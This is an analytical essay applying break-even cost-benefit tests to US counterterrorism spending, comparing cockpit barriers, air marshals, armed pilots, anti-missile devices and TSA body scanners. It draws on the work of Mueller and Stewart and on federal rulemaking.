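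Security spending might also be worth something because it makes people feel safer, even if it stops no attacks. The $75 billion came to $244 a year for each American. If people valued the reassurance that much, the spending would break even on that benefit alone. Another Econlib reader suggested that a few billion dollars of useless but visible security might be worthwhile if it made millions of people less afraid to fly.

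Mueller and Stewart answer that officials should spend public money where it saves the most lives, and should rely on average estimates rather than worst cases. They quote Sunstein's view that governments should respect people's special concern about certain risks, but not their factual mistakes. They also doubt that the government has been reassuring anyone. In 2004 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, announced that al-Qaeda's arrangements for an attack on the United States were 90 percent complete, and no attack followed. Attacks also do not always cause lasting fear. The one at Fort Hood caused little alarm and had almost no wider economic effect.

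The reassurance may still be worth at least $244 a person. But anyone who defends the spending on that ground needs some evidence that people feel safer, rather than an estimate of how many attacks the spending averts.

### Nuclear attacks and wars

The strongest case for the spending rests on preventing the largest losses. If a nuclear explosion in New York would cost $5 trillion, the $75 billion would break even by reducing the chance of one by 1.5 percentage points a year. In 2004 Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, judged that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years was more likely than not. Mueller and Stewart point out that this implies a chance of more than 6.6 percent a year. If Allison was right, the spending would break even by removing less than a quarter of the risk.

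Like Allison, other experts gave high estimates. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 percent a year. In a poll of 85 foreign policy experts in 2004 and 2005, the average estimate was a 29 percent chance of a nuclear explosion somewhere in the world within ten years, and most expected terrorists to be responsible. That is about 3.4 percent a year, though for the whole world rather than New York.

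Mueller thinks such an attack is far less likely, because terrorists would have to steal or build a bomb, move it and set it off without being caught. If the chance were one in a thousand a year, eliminating it would be worth $5 billion a year, or one-fifteenth of the cost. The experts' estimates and Mueller's therefore lead to opposite conclusions, and the record of 54 mostly small plots isn't enough to show which is right.

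But the spending also has to reduce the nuclear risk. Mueller and Stewart argue that anyone worried about nuclear terrorism should pay for tracking nuclear material and for undercover operations against people who try to sell it. Airport screening and guards at public buildings would do little to stop a nuclear bomb. This is a good argument against using the nuclear threat to defend the whole $75 billion, though the parts that work against nuclear terrorism could still be worth their cost.

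Wars raise a similar problem. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes put the cost of the Iraq war at $3 trillion. If another attack like September 11 would provoke such a war, preventing both would save $3.2 trillion, and the spending would have to avert only one attack every 43 years to break even. Mueller and Stewart treat such wars as a cost of overreaction, which governments can avoid. Canada did not go to war after terrorists bombed an Air India flight from Canada in 1985, killing 280 Canadians, and India did not attack Pakistan after the 2008 attacks in Mumbai.

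These examples show that restraint is possible, but not that the next president will choose it. An official deciding on security spending cannot control that choice, so they should count the expected cost of a war as part of the loss from an attack. Mueller and Stewart accept that preventing a war would be very valuable, but point out that after September 11 the United States paid for both the extra security and the wars.

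### One threshold for a whole budget

The table gives a separate threshold for each kind of attack, but the same spending can prevent several kinds. Suppose, for illustration, that each year it prevents ten Boston-size attacks, worth $5 billion in total, and one London-size attack, also worth $5 billion. Suppose it also prevents one September 11 every ten years, worth $20 billion a year, and one nuclear explosion in New York every 200 years, worth $25 billion a year. The combined benefit is $55 billion a year, although no single kind of attack accounts for more than a third of the $75 billion needed to break even. Someone who checked the table one row at a time would therefore think the spending was much further from breaking even than it is in this example.

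Mueller and Stewart acknowledge that an analyst can combine attacks of different sizes, but that article does not include such a mixture. In the mixture used here, more than four-fifths of the benefit comes from the two rarest kinds of attack, whose frequency is the hardest to estimate. Mueller and Stewart's argument is convincing for small and medium attacks, but it depends on much less certain judgments about the largest ones.

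The $75 billion also covers hundreds of activities, so we can learn little about any one of them from the total. Suppose that $15 billion of it averts $25 billion of losses a year, and the other $60 billion averts only $5 billion. The budget as a whole fails the test, since it costs $75 billion and saves $30 billion. A government that responded by cutting everything equally would lose some of its most useful programmes and keep most of the waste. A budget full of poor programmes can also pass because of one very effective one.

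Comparing countries can suggest that a budget is too large, but not which parts to cut. Mueller and Stewart estimated that the United Kingdom had raised its yearly counterterrorism spending by about $5 billion, or 0.23 percent of its national income, compared with 0.53 percent for the United States. Assuming it reduced risk by 45 percent, the British increase would break even if just over two London-size attacks a year would otherwise succeed. They considered even that number too high to be credible, although Britain may well have faced a greater threat from terrorists at home than the United States did.

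Mueller and Stewart found that hardened cockpit doors appear to be worth their cost, even though the counterterrorism budget as a whole does not. To decide which measures to keep, a government needs to know the cost and effect of each one. Mueller and Stewart examined these most closely for aviation security.

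## Which aviation security measures pass the test?

Stewart and Mueller's 2013 study compares three measures against one kind of attack, in which hijackers take over an airliner and crash it into a chosen target. All three back up the hardened cockpit door, which gives no protection while it is open, and on many flights a pilot has to open it to use the toilet or collect a meal. A secondary cockpit barrier is a light barrier across the front of the cabin. Federal air marshals are armed officers who travel on some flights, usually in first class, where they can watch the cockpit door. The Federal Flight Deck Officer programme lets volunteer pilots carry guns.

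### The layers that stop a hijacker

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) describes 21 layers of security, 15 before boarding and six in flight. Some, such as screening checked bags for bombs, have little to do with hijacking. Stewart and Mueller included 11 of the pre-boarding layers in their analysis, among them intelligence work, the no-fly list, document checks and the checkpoint where officers search passengers. Hijackers who get past these still have to overcome the passengers and crew and then enter the cockpit.

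Nobody has good data on how often each layer works, so Stewart and Mueller used guesses that they thought were low. They gave each pre-boarding layer a 10 percent chance of stopping a plot, although other researchers put the checkpoint alone at 50 percent or more. They gave passengers a 5 percent chance, the crew 10 percent, and any police officer who happens to be on board 1 percent. The hardened door got 75 percent, because hijackers might rush it while it is open. If the layers work independently, the chance of getting past all of them is:

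0.9^11 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.066

Of every 100 plots, about 31 get as far as boarding, 27 get past the people in the cabin, and between six and seven reach the controls. The existing layers therefore stop about 93 percent.

A new layer can affect only the 6.6 percent of plots that remain. Stewart and Mueller assumed that a secondary barrier would be as effective as the hardened door, so it would stop three-quarters of those plots, or 5 percent of all plots. Most reports put marshals on fewer than 5 percent of flights. Stewart and Mueller doubled this to a 10 percent chance that a marshal is on the targeted flight, since the service tries to cover the riskiest flights, and assumed that a marshal who is present always succeeds. Marshals would then stop 0.7 percent of all plots, rounded up to 1 percent. Armed pilots cover about five times as many flights as marshals, so Stewart and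 Mueller assumed a 25 percent chance that one is on the targeted flight. Armed pilots would then stop 1.7 percent of all plots, rounded up to 2 percent.

The assumption that marshals always succeed is generous. In 2011 RTCA, a body that writes aviation standards, concluded that a trained and armed team could rush an open cockpit in seconds. A marshal might not get out of his seat in time.

### What each measure costs, and what it must prevent

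Marshals cost about $1.2 billion a year. The government paid $950 million of that, and airlines lost about $250 million in ticket sales by giving marshals free seats. Armed pilots cost the government $22 million. By one estimate, a marshal costs $3,300 per flight and an armed pilot costs $15. Barriers cost about $30,000 per aircraft.

To estimate the loss from one attack, Stewart and Mueller started with the $200 billion cost of September 11. Two aircraft did most of that damage at the World Trade Center, so Stewart and Mueller took half, $100 billion, as the most damage one aircraft could do. Their low figure was $10 billion, for an attack like the one on the Pentagon. Deaths and damage there cost less than $2 billion, and wider disruption accounts for the rest of the $10 billion. They used $50 billion as a reasonable average.

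The table gives the resulting thresholds. Its last row shows a package of all three measures, with spending on the pilot programme doubled to $44 million and spending on the marshals cut by three-quarters to $300 million.

| Measure | Cost per year | Share of all plots stopped | Plots needed to break even | Otherwise-successful attacks needed | Hijackings it must avert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
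| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5% | 1 every 200 years | 1 every 2,800 years | 1 every 3,700 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2% | 1 every 50 years | 1 every 570 years | 1 every 2,300 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 2.4 a year | 1 every 4 years | 1 every 42 years |
| Package | $357.5 million | 6% | 1 every 8 years | 1 every 120 years | 1 every 140 years |

The figures in the "plots needed" column come from Stewart and Mueller, who published them as annual probabilities of 0.5 percent for barriers, 2 percent for armed pilots, 240 percent for marshals and 12 percent for the package. These rates include the many plots that other layers would stop anyway. The next column corrects for that, and also avoids Stewart and Mueller's rounding of 0.7 percent to 1 percent, which made marshals look better than they should. With 0.7 percent, marshals would need 3.6 plots a year.

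The correction makes the marshals' threshold seem much less absurd, but marshals still seem to fail the test. They break even if one hijacking every four years would get past every other security measure. Marshals would stop only a tenth of these, so at that rate about four would have succeeded in the 20 years after airlines finished fitting hardened doors in 2003. None did, and the chance of that at the break-even rate is only about 1 percent. The same record is almost no help in judging whether barriers are worthwhile, because their threshold of one attack every 2,800 years is far too low to test with 20 years of data.

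### Why the cheap measures win

Barriers, armed pilots and marshals can be compared using only each measure's own cost and effectiveness. Each would face the same 6.6 percent of plots that the other layers fail to stop, so that figure doesn't affect the comparison. For each percentage point of those remaining plots stopped, barriers cost $180,000 a year, armed pilots $880,000 and marshals $120 million.

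The order of the layers doesn't affect the formula, because the chances multiply to the same result in any order. But a measure near the end of the chain can be cheap, because every hijacker who wants the controls has to go through one narrow doorway, and a single piece of equipment there can protect every flight for the life of the aircraft. A marshal protects only the flight he is on and draws a salary every year. Airport layers have to examine everyone who flies, but they also catch people with bombs, which a cockpit barrier can't do, so a comparison based only on hijackings understates their value.

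The hardened doors themselves do well for the same reason. They cost airlines $300 million to $500 million over ten years, including the extra fuel to carry them. At about $40 million a year, they break even if they avert one $50 billion hijacking every 1,250 years. They can also do harm, because they protect an attacker who is already in the cockpit. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out and crashed the aircraft in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. An analyst should count the risk of such crashes as a cost of the doors. Likewise, the $22 million figure for armed pilots leaves out any accidents with their guns.

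Stewart and Mueller tested their result by varying their assumptions. They halved the effectiveness of the barrier, then of the hardened door. They assumed that passengers and crew never help, raised the checkpoint's detection rate to 50 percent, and varied the loss from $10 billion to $200 billion. Under the worst combination of assumptions, barriers would break even only if the annual chance of a plot were at least 4.5 percent, and armed pilots only if it were at least 22 percent. Marshals would require at least 30 percent even under the combination most favorable to them.

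The ranking would hold even with much larger errors. Armed pilots would become better value than a barrier only if the barrier stopped fewer than 15 percent of the hijackers who reach it. Even if marshals stopped every hijacking that got past the other layers, they would cost more than 13 times as much as armed pilots for each percentage point. Counting the deterrence of hijackers who can't tell which flights have marshals would not change the ranking, because marshals can't stop more than 100 percent of hijackings. Deterrence could change whether marshals pass the test, though. If they stopped every attack that got past the other layers, they would break even at one such attack every 42 years, which is more plausible than one every four.

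The assumption that layers work independently is harder to test by changing numbers. Before September 11, airlines told crews to cooperate with hijackers. The Congressional Research Service (2023) points out that this policy would have made hardened doors and secondary barriers largely irrelevant, since a crew that cooperates will open them. The doors are useful now partly because crews refuse to open them. Other layers may fail in the same situation. A marshal and an alert passenger might both be too slow to stop a sudden rush, in which case having both adds little. Stewart and Mueller acknowledge such links, but their formula does not include them.

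### A cheaper mix

Stewart and Mueller concluded that their package could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year with, at most, a negligible effect on security. Their own figures support the stronger claim that it would also improve security. About 4.5 of every 100 plots would succeed with marshals and armed pilots as they were and no barriers, compared with 0.8 with the package. The package therefore removes more than four-fifths of the remaining risk and costs $865 million a year less.

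Most of the improvement comes from the barriers. Keeping the marshals at full strength as well would cost another $900 million a year and stop about one more plot in every 1,600. That would be worthwhile only if there were about 29 hijacking plots a year.

The $300 million left for marshals fails by the same margin, since each dollar spent on them reduces risk equally little. The package passes because the barriers and pilots cost so little. Stewart and Mueller kept some marshals so that the service could still cover particular flights when there was a credible threat. That is a reasonable aim, but their calculation doesn't include a value for it.

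### Missiles fired from outside the airport

An attacker with a shoulder-fired missile can avoid nearly all of these layers because he never has to enter the airport. In November 2002, militants fired at an Israeli airliner near Mombasa, Kenya, and narrowly missed. These missiles home in on engine heat, and military aircraft carry devices that detect and deflect them. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, published a proposal to fit such devices to all 6,800 American airliners at an estimated cost of $11 billion, or $1.6 million per aircraft, plus $2.1 billion a year to operate them.

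In *Should We Protect Commercial Airplanes Against Surface-to-Air Missile Attacks by Terrorists?*, von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan (2006) used a decision tree, a diagram of each choice's possible outcomes and their probabilities, to work out when anti-missile devices would be worth buying. The tree covered whether terrorists attack, whether the missile hits, how much the economy loses, and whether the attackers might use another method. They found the devices could be cost-effective if the chance of an attack within ten years was above about 40 percent, the economic loss was above about $75 billion, and the devices cost less than about $15 billion.

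Those three limits depend on one another. A 40 percent chance of losing $75 billion is an expected loss of $30 billion, so devices that cost $15 billion have to remove half of it to break even. If the loss were larger, a smaller chance of attack would be enough. But the proposal Cato published would cost $32 billion over ten years, before discounting. With the same 40 percent chance and devices that remove half the risk, the loss would have to reach $160 billion.

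Whether an attack could cost that much depends mainly on how long people stop flying. RAND estimated that shooting down one airliner would cost between $1.4 billion, if air traffic stopped for a day, and $70.7 billion, if the shutdown lasted much longer. Von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan used losses as high as $250 billion, but that figure was for a concerted attack with several missiles, according to the University of Southern California's engineering school. The devices therefore fail at these costs if the threat is a single missile, but might pass if it is a coordinated attack with a 40 percent chance of happening within ten years. AIN, an aviation news service, reported in 2007 that RAND judged the devices too expensive as then proposed.

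A survey suggested the opposite. *Valuing a Homeland Security Policy* reports that in 2006 American households were willing to pay between $100 and $220 a year for the devices. With roughly 115 million households, that is at least $11 billion a year, several times the cost. Some of the difference may be the value people place on feeling safe, and some may come from overestimating the danger. We can't tell from the survey total how much comes from each, so it is weak evidence that the devices would prevent enough damage to repay their cost.

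### The 2023 barrier rule

Congress ordered secondary barriers on new airliners in 2018, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) completed the rule in June 2023. The FAA's *Installation and Operation of Flightdeck Installed Physical Secondary Barriers* (2023) estimates a cost of $35,000 per barrier. It estimates a total cost, including training, of $236.5 million over 49 years at a 7 percent discount rate, equivalent to $20.3 million a year.

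The FAA refused to endorse a later version of Stewart and Mueller's layered analysis because its officials thought the effectiveness of each layer was too uncertain. They noted that Stewart and Mueller estimated checkpoint screening to be 15 percent effective, while other researchers estimated 50 percent. The officials ran a break-even analysis instead. They estimated that September 11 had cost New York City $71.5 billion, including $32.6 billion for the people killed, and used half the total, $35.7 billion, as the loss from one aircraft. They then divided $236.5 million by $35.7 billion and reported that, if barriers always work, the rule would break even at a 0.66 percent chance of an attack per year, or one attack every 151 years.

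That calculation is wrong because it compares 49 years of costs with one year of risk, as a commenter who appears to have been Stewart or Mueller pointed out. Dividing the yearly cost by the loss gives 0.057 percent a year, or one attack every 1,760 years. The FAA answered that the commenter himself had called barriers cost-effective at one attack every 150 years. He had, but barriers that are cost-effective at that rate may also be cost-effective at a much lower one.

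The corrected figure is somewhat too low, because it treats every aircraft as protected from the start. The FAA did not expect the whole fleet to have barriers until 2047. If coverage grows steadily until then, the threshold roughly doubles, to about one attack every 800 years. Even then, the FAA's threshold was about five times too high, which made its rule look harder to justify than it was.

The rule was due to apply to aircraft built after August 25, 2025. Airlines for America, which represents the large carriers, asked for two more years because the FAA had not yet certified a barrier, Shepardson reported for Reuters. The FAA gave them one year. New airliners for American carriers have needed a barrier since August 25, 2026, with what the pilots' union calls "very limited exemptions" (Kirby 2026, *ALPA urges FAA to require secondary cockpit barrier retrofits*). The regional airline Horizon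 Air had asked for a further year to comply, FlightGlobal reported.

### Should older aircraft have barriers too?

The rule leaves out about 5,900 airliners already in service. In 2024 Congress told the FAA to require barriers on those too, and the pilots' union is pressing it to do so. An advisory committee of airlines, manufacturers and unions could not agree on how to apply the requirement, so the FAA's *Secondary Flightdeck Barrier on Commercial Passenger Aircraft Aviation Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2025) presents separate proposals from three working groups. One group wanted to limit the requirement to aircraft certified for 125 or more passengers and to give airlines at least eight years.

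Another group estimated that fitting a barrier to an existing aircraft would cost about $87,500, two and a half times as much as fitting one to a new aircraft, because airlines would have to rebuild cabins that have no room for it. The group assumed much smaller losses than Stewart and Mueller did. It valued passengers' lives at $13.7 million each and doubled the total to cover all other losses, which gave $8.2 billion for a large widebody aircraft, $4.9 billion for a narrowbody and $2 billion for a regional jet. It then multiplied each loss by the assumed chance that a pilot opens the cockpit door during a flight, which was 100 percent for the widebody, 50 percent for the narrowbody and 20 percent for the regional jet. This reduced the benefit for a regional jet to $406 million, and the group concluded that regional aircraft did not reach the threshold.

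To support its low loss estimates, the group listed eight crashes in populated areas, none of which killed more than 12 people on the ground. But seven were accidents and the eighth was the Lockerbie bombing, so nobody was steering any of these aircraft at a target. Barriers are meant to stop hijackers, who would choose what to hit. The group's case is stronger for regional jets, which carry far less fuel and often land before a pilot needs to leave the cockpit.

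The assumed loss from a hijacking affects the result more than the extra cost of installation. Fitting all 5,900 aircraft at $87,500 each would cost $516 million, or about $43 million a year over 15 years at 3 percent. To break even, the barriers would have to avert one hijacking every 1,160 years with Stewart and Mueller's $50 billion loss, or one every 112 years with the group's figure for a narrowbody. People who disagree about retrofits could therefore make more progress by discussing what a hijacked airliner is likely to hit than the price of a barrier.

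Passengers still try to get into cockpits. *What an airline passenger encounters when they try to storm a cockpit* (Skores, 2026) describes a man on a Frontier Airlines flight to Chicago in May 2026 who tried to open an exit door and then to force his way into the cockpit. Counting every such incident as an attack would greatly overstate the attack rate, because the losses used here assume that someone takes control of the aircraft and crashes it.

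### Shoes, PreCheck and the marshals today

The same test applies when a government relaxes a measure. In 2006, TSA began requiring passengers to take off their shoes in response to the shoe bomber of 2001. In July 2025 the Homeland Security Secretary, Kristi Noem, ended the requirement, citing better technology and other layers of security. Suppose, for illustration, that it took 500 million passengers a year 36 seconds each, and that their time is worth $40 an hour. The lost time would be worth $200 million a year. If the loss of an airliner to a bomb costs $15 billion, the requirement would have had to prevent one such loss every 75 years to break even.

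The other layers Noem mentioned affect this calculation. If body scanners and other checks would find nine out of ten shoe bombs anyway, taking shoes off can help only with the tenth, and bombers would have to try at least once every seven or eight years for the rule to break even. But the same argument could justify dropping almost any layer, as long as the others remain. In Stewart and Mueller's model, removing one pre-boarding layer lets about 11 percent more hijackings succeed, and removing all eleven lets more than three times as many succeed. A government that cuts several layers should therefore assess the cuts together.

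PreCheck, which TSA started in 2011, offers faster, lighter screening to passengers who pay a fee and pass a background check. They can keep their shoes and belts on. Suppose ordinary screening catches 50 percent of attackers and the PreCheck lane catches 40 percent. If one attacker in ten joins PreCheck, the overall rate falls only to 49 percent. If officers use the time they save to raise the ordinary lane's rate to 52 percent, the overall rate rises to almost 51 percent, and the programme improves security as well as saving time. The result depends on how well the background check keeps attackers out, which is hard to measure because so few attackers try to join.

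The government has assigned about 200 air marshals to guard deportation flights, according to Particle.news' *TSA Keeps 200 Air Marshals on ICE Deportation Flights Despite Security Concerns*. A group representing marshals complained to the department's inspector general that this took them away from counterterrorism, while TSA said it had maintained their numbers on commercial flights. AAAE's *Airport Alert* reported that the 2026 budget request also included marshals among the staff who would help with World Cup screening.

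If the marshals' group is right, Stewart and Mueller's model suggests that passengers lost little protection. Moving 200 of the roughly 3,000 marshals would let one more hijacking succeed in every 2,300 plots. Even with one plot a year, the lost protection would be worth about $22 million, while the 200 marshals cost about $80 million.

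## What happened when the US government applied the test to its own security rules?

TSA published a break-even analysis of its airport body scanners in March 2016, about eight years after it began paying for them. The scanners can find nonmetallic explosives, which metal detectors miss. TSA calculated that the scanners would break even if they prevented one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years. By then it had about 793 machines in use, and roughly two-thirds of their ten-year cost had already been incurred.

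### Scanners first, analysis later

Congress told TSA in 2004 to give high priority to equipment that could detect non-metallic weapons and explosives. According to Judge Ginsburg (2011) in *Electronic Privacy Information, et al v. DHS, et al*, TSA began in 2007 to scan selected passengers who had already walked through a metal detector. In 2009 it tried the scanners as the main check at a few airports. Early in 2010, soon after the underwear bomber's attempt, it decided to make them the main check everywhere, and by the end of the year it had 486 scanners at 78 airports.

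The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, said in March 2010 that a cost-benefit analysis of the scanners was important. TSA's analysts completed a version in June 2011, but TSA classified it as secret.

A lawsuit led to the public analysis. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued TSA in the federal appeals court in Washington in 2010. In July 2011 the court rejected EPIC's claim that the scanners were unconstitutional, but ruled that TSA should have published its plan and asked for comments before scanning so many people. The court let TSA keep using the scanners while the agency wrote a proper regulation, because removing them would have disrupted airport security.

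TSA had treated the scanners as an operational matter rather than a regulation, but a regulation this expensive needs a published assessment of its costs and benefits. Without EPIC's lawsuit, TSA might never have published a break-even threshold.

The court told TSA to act promptly, but the regulation took almost five years. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Sues over TSA’s Body Scanners* reports that EPIC went back to court in July 2012 because TSA had done nothing for a year. TSA issued a proposal in March 2013. In October 2015, according to EPIC's *D.C. Circuit Orders TSA to Produce Schedule for Final Rule* (2015), the court gave TSA 30 days to submit a plan for finishing the regulation.

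### A proposal without a threshold

TSA's proposal in the Federal Register (2013) estimated the cost of the scanners at $841 million for 2008 to 2011 and $1.5 billion for 2012 to 2015. TSA did not estimate how much the scanners reduced the risk of an attack. It said that the chance of a successful attack "generally decreases" as it installs more scanners, and that the results of its risk analysis were classified.

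Economists working for the Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Report Card* (2013) gave the proposal 11 points out of 30. They thought TSA had written its analysis to justify a decision it had already made. They also pointed out that TSA had not done a break-even analysis, although the Department of Homeland Security had done them for some of its other proposed rules.

The most detailed criticism came from Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) at the Cato Institute. In *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, they accepted that TSA might need to hide how the machines worked, how often they failed and what it knew about particular plots, but argued that none of this justified hiding the conclusions. An analyst could begin by assuming that the scanners worked. If they weren't worth their cost even then, nobody would need to know the secret error rate. Otherwise, TSA could test the assumption,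 in secret if necessary.

This argument is right and applies especially well to break-even analysis, because the number of attacks the scanners must avert depends only on their cost and the loss from an attack. TSA could have published that number in 2013 using public prices, passenger counts and the VSL, which were the only inputs it used when it eventually did the calculation in 2016.

### The critics' own threshold

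Harper and colleagues also offered their own threshold. They assumed that a bomber who had already reached the checkpoint had a 90 percent chance of getting past the existing checks, a 50 percent chance of avoiding interference from passengers and crew, a 75 percent chance of setting off the bomb and a 75 percent chance of the explosion bringing down the aircraft. Multiplied together, these give him a 25 percent chance of success. They then assumed that a scanner would stop 85 to 90 percent of the bombers who would otherwise succeed, which cuts his chance to about 3 percent.

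Assuming that the scanners cost $1.2 billion a year and that a successful attack causes a loss of $25 billion, they calculated that the scanners would break even at an attack rate of 22 percent a year, or about one attack every five years. That is the rate at which bombers would have to reach the checkpoint, though they described it as the rate of attacks that would succeed without scanners. Three-quarters of those bombers would fail even without scanners, so the break-even rate for attacks that would otherwise succeed is about one every 18 years. The scanners would have to avert one every 21 years.

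The difference weakens their conclusion. They wrote that it was an enormous stretch to expect terrorists to go from no successes in a decade to one every five years. But if the true threshold is one success every 18 years, attacks succeeding at that rate would still leave about a 60 percent chance of seeing none in the nine years between September 11 and the general use of scanners. Better evidence is that nobody seems to have tried to carry a bomb on his body through an American checkpoint in those years. If bombers reached checkpoints at the break-even rate, the chance of that would be about one in seven, which is some evidence against the scanners but far from overwhelming.

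Other critics told TSA that the scanners would have to prevent more than one attack every two years, repeating the error in Stewart and Mueller's 2011 study. The right number is one every 22 years, but TSA did not correct them in its published reply.

### How TSA got 5.25 to 23.5 years

TSA (2016) added a break-even analysis to the final rule in response to these comments. It estimated the loss if a passenger set off a bomb on each of five types of aircraft, assuming that everyone on board would die. It multiplied the number of seats and crew by the share of places usually filled, then by a VSL of $9.1 million, and added the price of the aircraft and about $900,000 for the emergency response. Dividing each total by $204.57 million, the yearly cost of the scanners, gives the number of years within which they must avert one attack to break even.

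| Aircraft | People on board (about) | Loss from one attack | Scanners must avert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-700 | 110 | $1.08 billion | 1 attack every 5.25 years |
| Airbus A320 | 133 | $1.31 billion | 1 every 6.4 years |
| Boeing 737-800 | 148 | $1.43 billion | 1 every 7 years |
| Boeing 777-200 | 274 | $2.79 billion | 1 every 13.6 years |
| Airbus A380 | 479 | $4.81 billion | 1 every 23.5 years |

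TSA divided a yearly cost by the loss from one attack and correctly described the result as the number of attacks to avert. It therefore avoided both the critics' mistake and the one the FAA later made with cockpit barriers.

The range from 5.25 to 23.5 years shows only how the threshold changes with the size of the aircraft. It is not a margin of error, because TSA used a single cost and a single VSL throughout and never varied them to show how uncertain the result was. The 23.5-year figure assumes an attack on the world's largest airliner, which no American airline flies. The thresholds for the three medium-sized aircraft, which TSA described as typical of cross-country and other popular routes, are all between five and seven years.

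### A cheaper scanner on paper

In 2013, TSA estimated the scanners' yearly cost at $295.56 million. To break even, they would have needed to avert one attack every 3.6 years for the smallest aircraft or one every 16.3 years for the largest. The final rule cut the cost by 31 percent, which lengthened these intervals by 44 percent.

The cut in estimated staffing costs was larger than the total reduction. TSA lowered its staffing estimate from $216 million a year to $117 million because it now counted only the hours officers spent running scanners. It also lowered its estimate of equipment costs by $14 million and assumed a machine would last ten years instead of eight. Its estimate of training costs rose by $22 million.

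In its budget request for 2011, the department asked for $219 million to pay 5,355 officers and managers to run 500 scanners, or about $440,000 per machine. In the final rule, TSA allowed about $180,000 per machine. New software justifies some of the difference, although a reader could suspect TSA of choosing the lower figure to make the scanners look better. The early scanners produced an image of each passenger's body, which an officer in another room had to examine. By May 2013 TSA had given every machine software that marks suspicious objects on a generic outline, so it no longer needed those officers. Its estimated staff costs fell from $198 million in 2013 to $131 million in 2014.

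The $204.57 million is also an average over ten years, including the first two, when TSA had few scanners and spent little more than $40 million a year on them. Money already spent doesn't matter when deciding whether to keep using the machines. TSA gave a separate figure of $235.56 million a year for 2015 to 2017. At that cost, the scanners had to avert one attack every 4.6 to 20.4 years to break even.

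### What TSA left out

Some of TSA's omissions made the scanners look worse. It counted the aircraft and the people on board, but not the passengers who would stop flying after an attack or the wider damage to the economy. TSA said it lacked the data to estimate these losses and acknowledged that its analysis therefore understated the benefits. This omission matters more than any dispute about staffing. The table shows how the interval between averted attacks changes with the cost and the loss. Stewart and Mueller's 2011 study used the $26 billion average loss and the $1.2 billion cost.

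| Yearly cost of scanners | Loss of $1.08 billion | Loss of $4.81 billion | Loss of $26 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $204.57 million (2016 rule) | 5.25 years | 23.5 years | 127 years |
| $295.56 million (2013 proposal) | 3.6 years | 16.3 years | 88 years |
| $1.2 billion (Stewart and Mueller) | 11 months | 4 years | 22 years |

Stewart and Mueller's corrected threshold of 22 years is within TSA's published range, near the end that is easiest to meet. They assumed a cost almost six times as high as TSA's, because they expected 1,800 scanners and scaled up an early TSA estimate for the first 1,000. They also assumed a loss five to 24 times as high, which largely cancels out the difference in cost. TSA and its best-known critics roughly agreed on how many attacks the scanners had to avert, though they disagreed about whether the scanners were worthwhile.

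Other omissions made the scanners look better. Harper and colleagues suggested that worry about delays might lead each passenger to allow one more minute per flight. At $40 an hour and 726 million passengers a year, that would cost $484 million, more than twice TSA's estimate for the whole programme. TSA answered that the scanners lengthened the wait only for the 1 percent or so of passengers who chose a pat-down instead, and it valued their lost time at $2.6 million a year. The extra minute was a guess, but Australian trials found that scanning did take longer, though only by several seconds.

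Critics also feared that scanners would lead people to drive instead of fly, and some estimated that this would cause 500 more deaths a year. TSA replied convincingly that the study behind that estimate appeared in 2007, before the scanners, and measured the effect of much broader changes to airport security after September 11.

TSA did not price the loss of privacy, which had prompted the lawsuit. It said it couldn't, and that no commenter had offered a method. But the question in Circular A-4, which TSA quoted several times, covers unpriced costs as well as unpriced benefits. Suppose, for illustration, that scanners examine 200 million passengers a year, and that passengers would pay an average of $1 each to avoid the scan. This would add $200 million to the yearly cost and shorten the intervals to between 2.7 and 11.9 years. Readers can replace the $1 with any figure from zero up, depending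 on how harmless or humiliating they find the scans.

### The secret analysis

In April 2024 a government appeals panel declassified much of the secret 2011 analysis. It kept some passages redacted, including the chances that particular kinds of attack would succeed. But it released estimates of how much the scanners would reduce those chances in relative terms, which is the quantity missing from the 2016 rule.

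TSA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) for the Procurement of Advanced Imaging Technology (AIT)* (2011) distinguishes between capable attackers, who have money, skill and time to plan, and less capable ones. The analysts compared each group's chance of success with and without the scanners. On their most cautious forecast, full deployment would reduce the chance of success by 21 percent for capable attackers and by 48 percent for less capable ones.

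These percentages can serve as the risk reduction r if a successful attack does the same damage with or without scanners and no attacker gives up or changes plans because of them. The table below combines the percentages with the cost and losses in the 2016 rule to calculate thresholds. It is only an illustration, because TSA did not publish this calculation.

| | Boeing 737-700 | Airbus A380 |
|---|---|---|
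| Attacks the scanners must avert | 1 every 5.25 years | 1 every 23.5 years |
| Otherwise-successful attacks needed, if attackers are less capable (48%) | 1 every 2.5 years | 1 every 11.3 years |
| Otherwise-successful attacks needed, if attackers are capable (21%) | 1 every 1.1 years | 1 every 4.9 years |

If all the attackers were capable, the scanners would pay for themselves only if terrorists would otherwise bring down a medium-sized airliner from an American airport nearly every year. This is much harder to believe than one averted attack every five years, although the cost and the loss are the same. But the result depends heavily on leaving out the wider economic damage. With a loss of $26 billion, the scanners would break even if they faced one attack that would otherwise succeed every 27 years from capable attackers, or every 61 years from less capable ones.

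The percentages come from a computer model that TSA commissioned from Boeing, and there are good reasons to distrust it. RAND evaluated the model for TSA, and Harper and colleagues summarised RAND's criticisms. The model needed thousands of inputs, many of which nobody could estimate precisely, and could produce results that were "completely wrong". It ran too slowly for RAND or Boeing to check properly how much the results depended on the assumptions. It also assumed that no attack could be deterred.

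Some of the other weaknesses bias the results in opposite directions. The analysts deliberately favoured the attacker and assumed that the machines would never improve, so the real reductions may have been larger. But they also assumed full deployment, which TSA then planned as 1,800 scanners, while the 2016 cost covers only 793. Comparing the effect of the larger programme with the cost of the smaller one may make the scanners look more cost-effective than they were.

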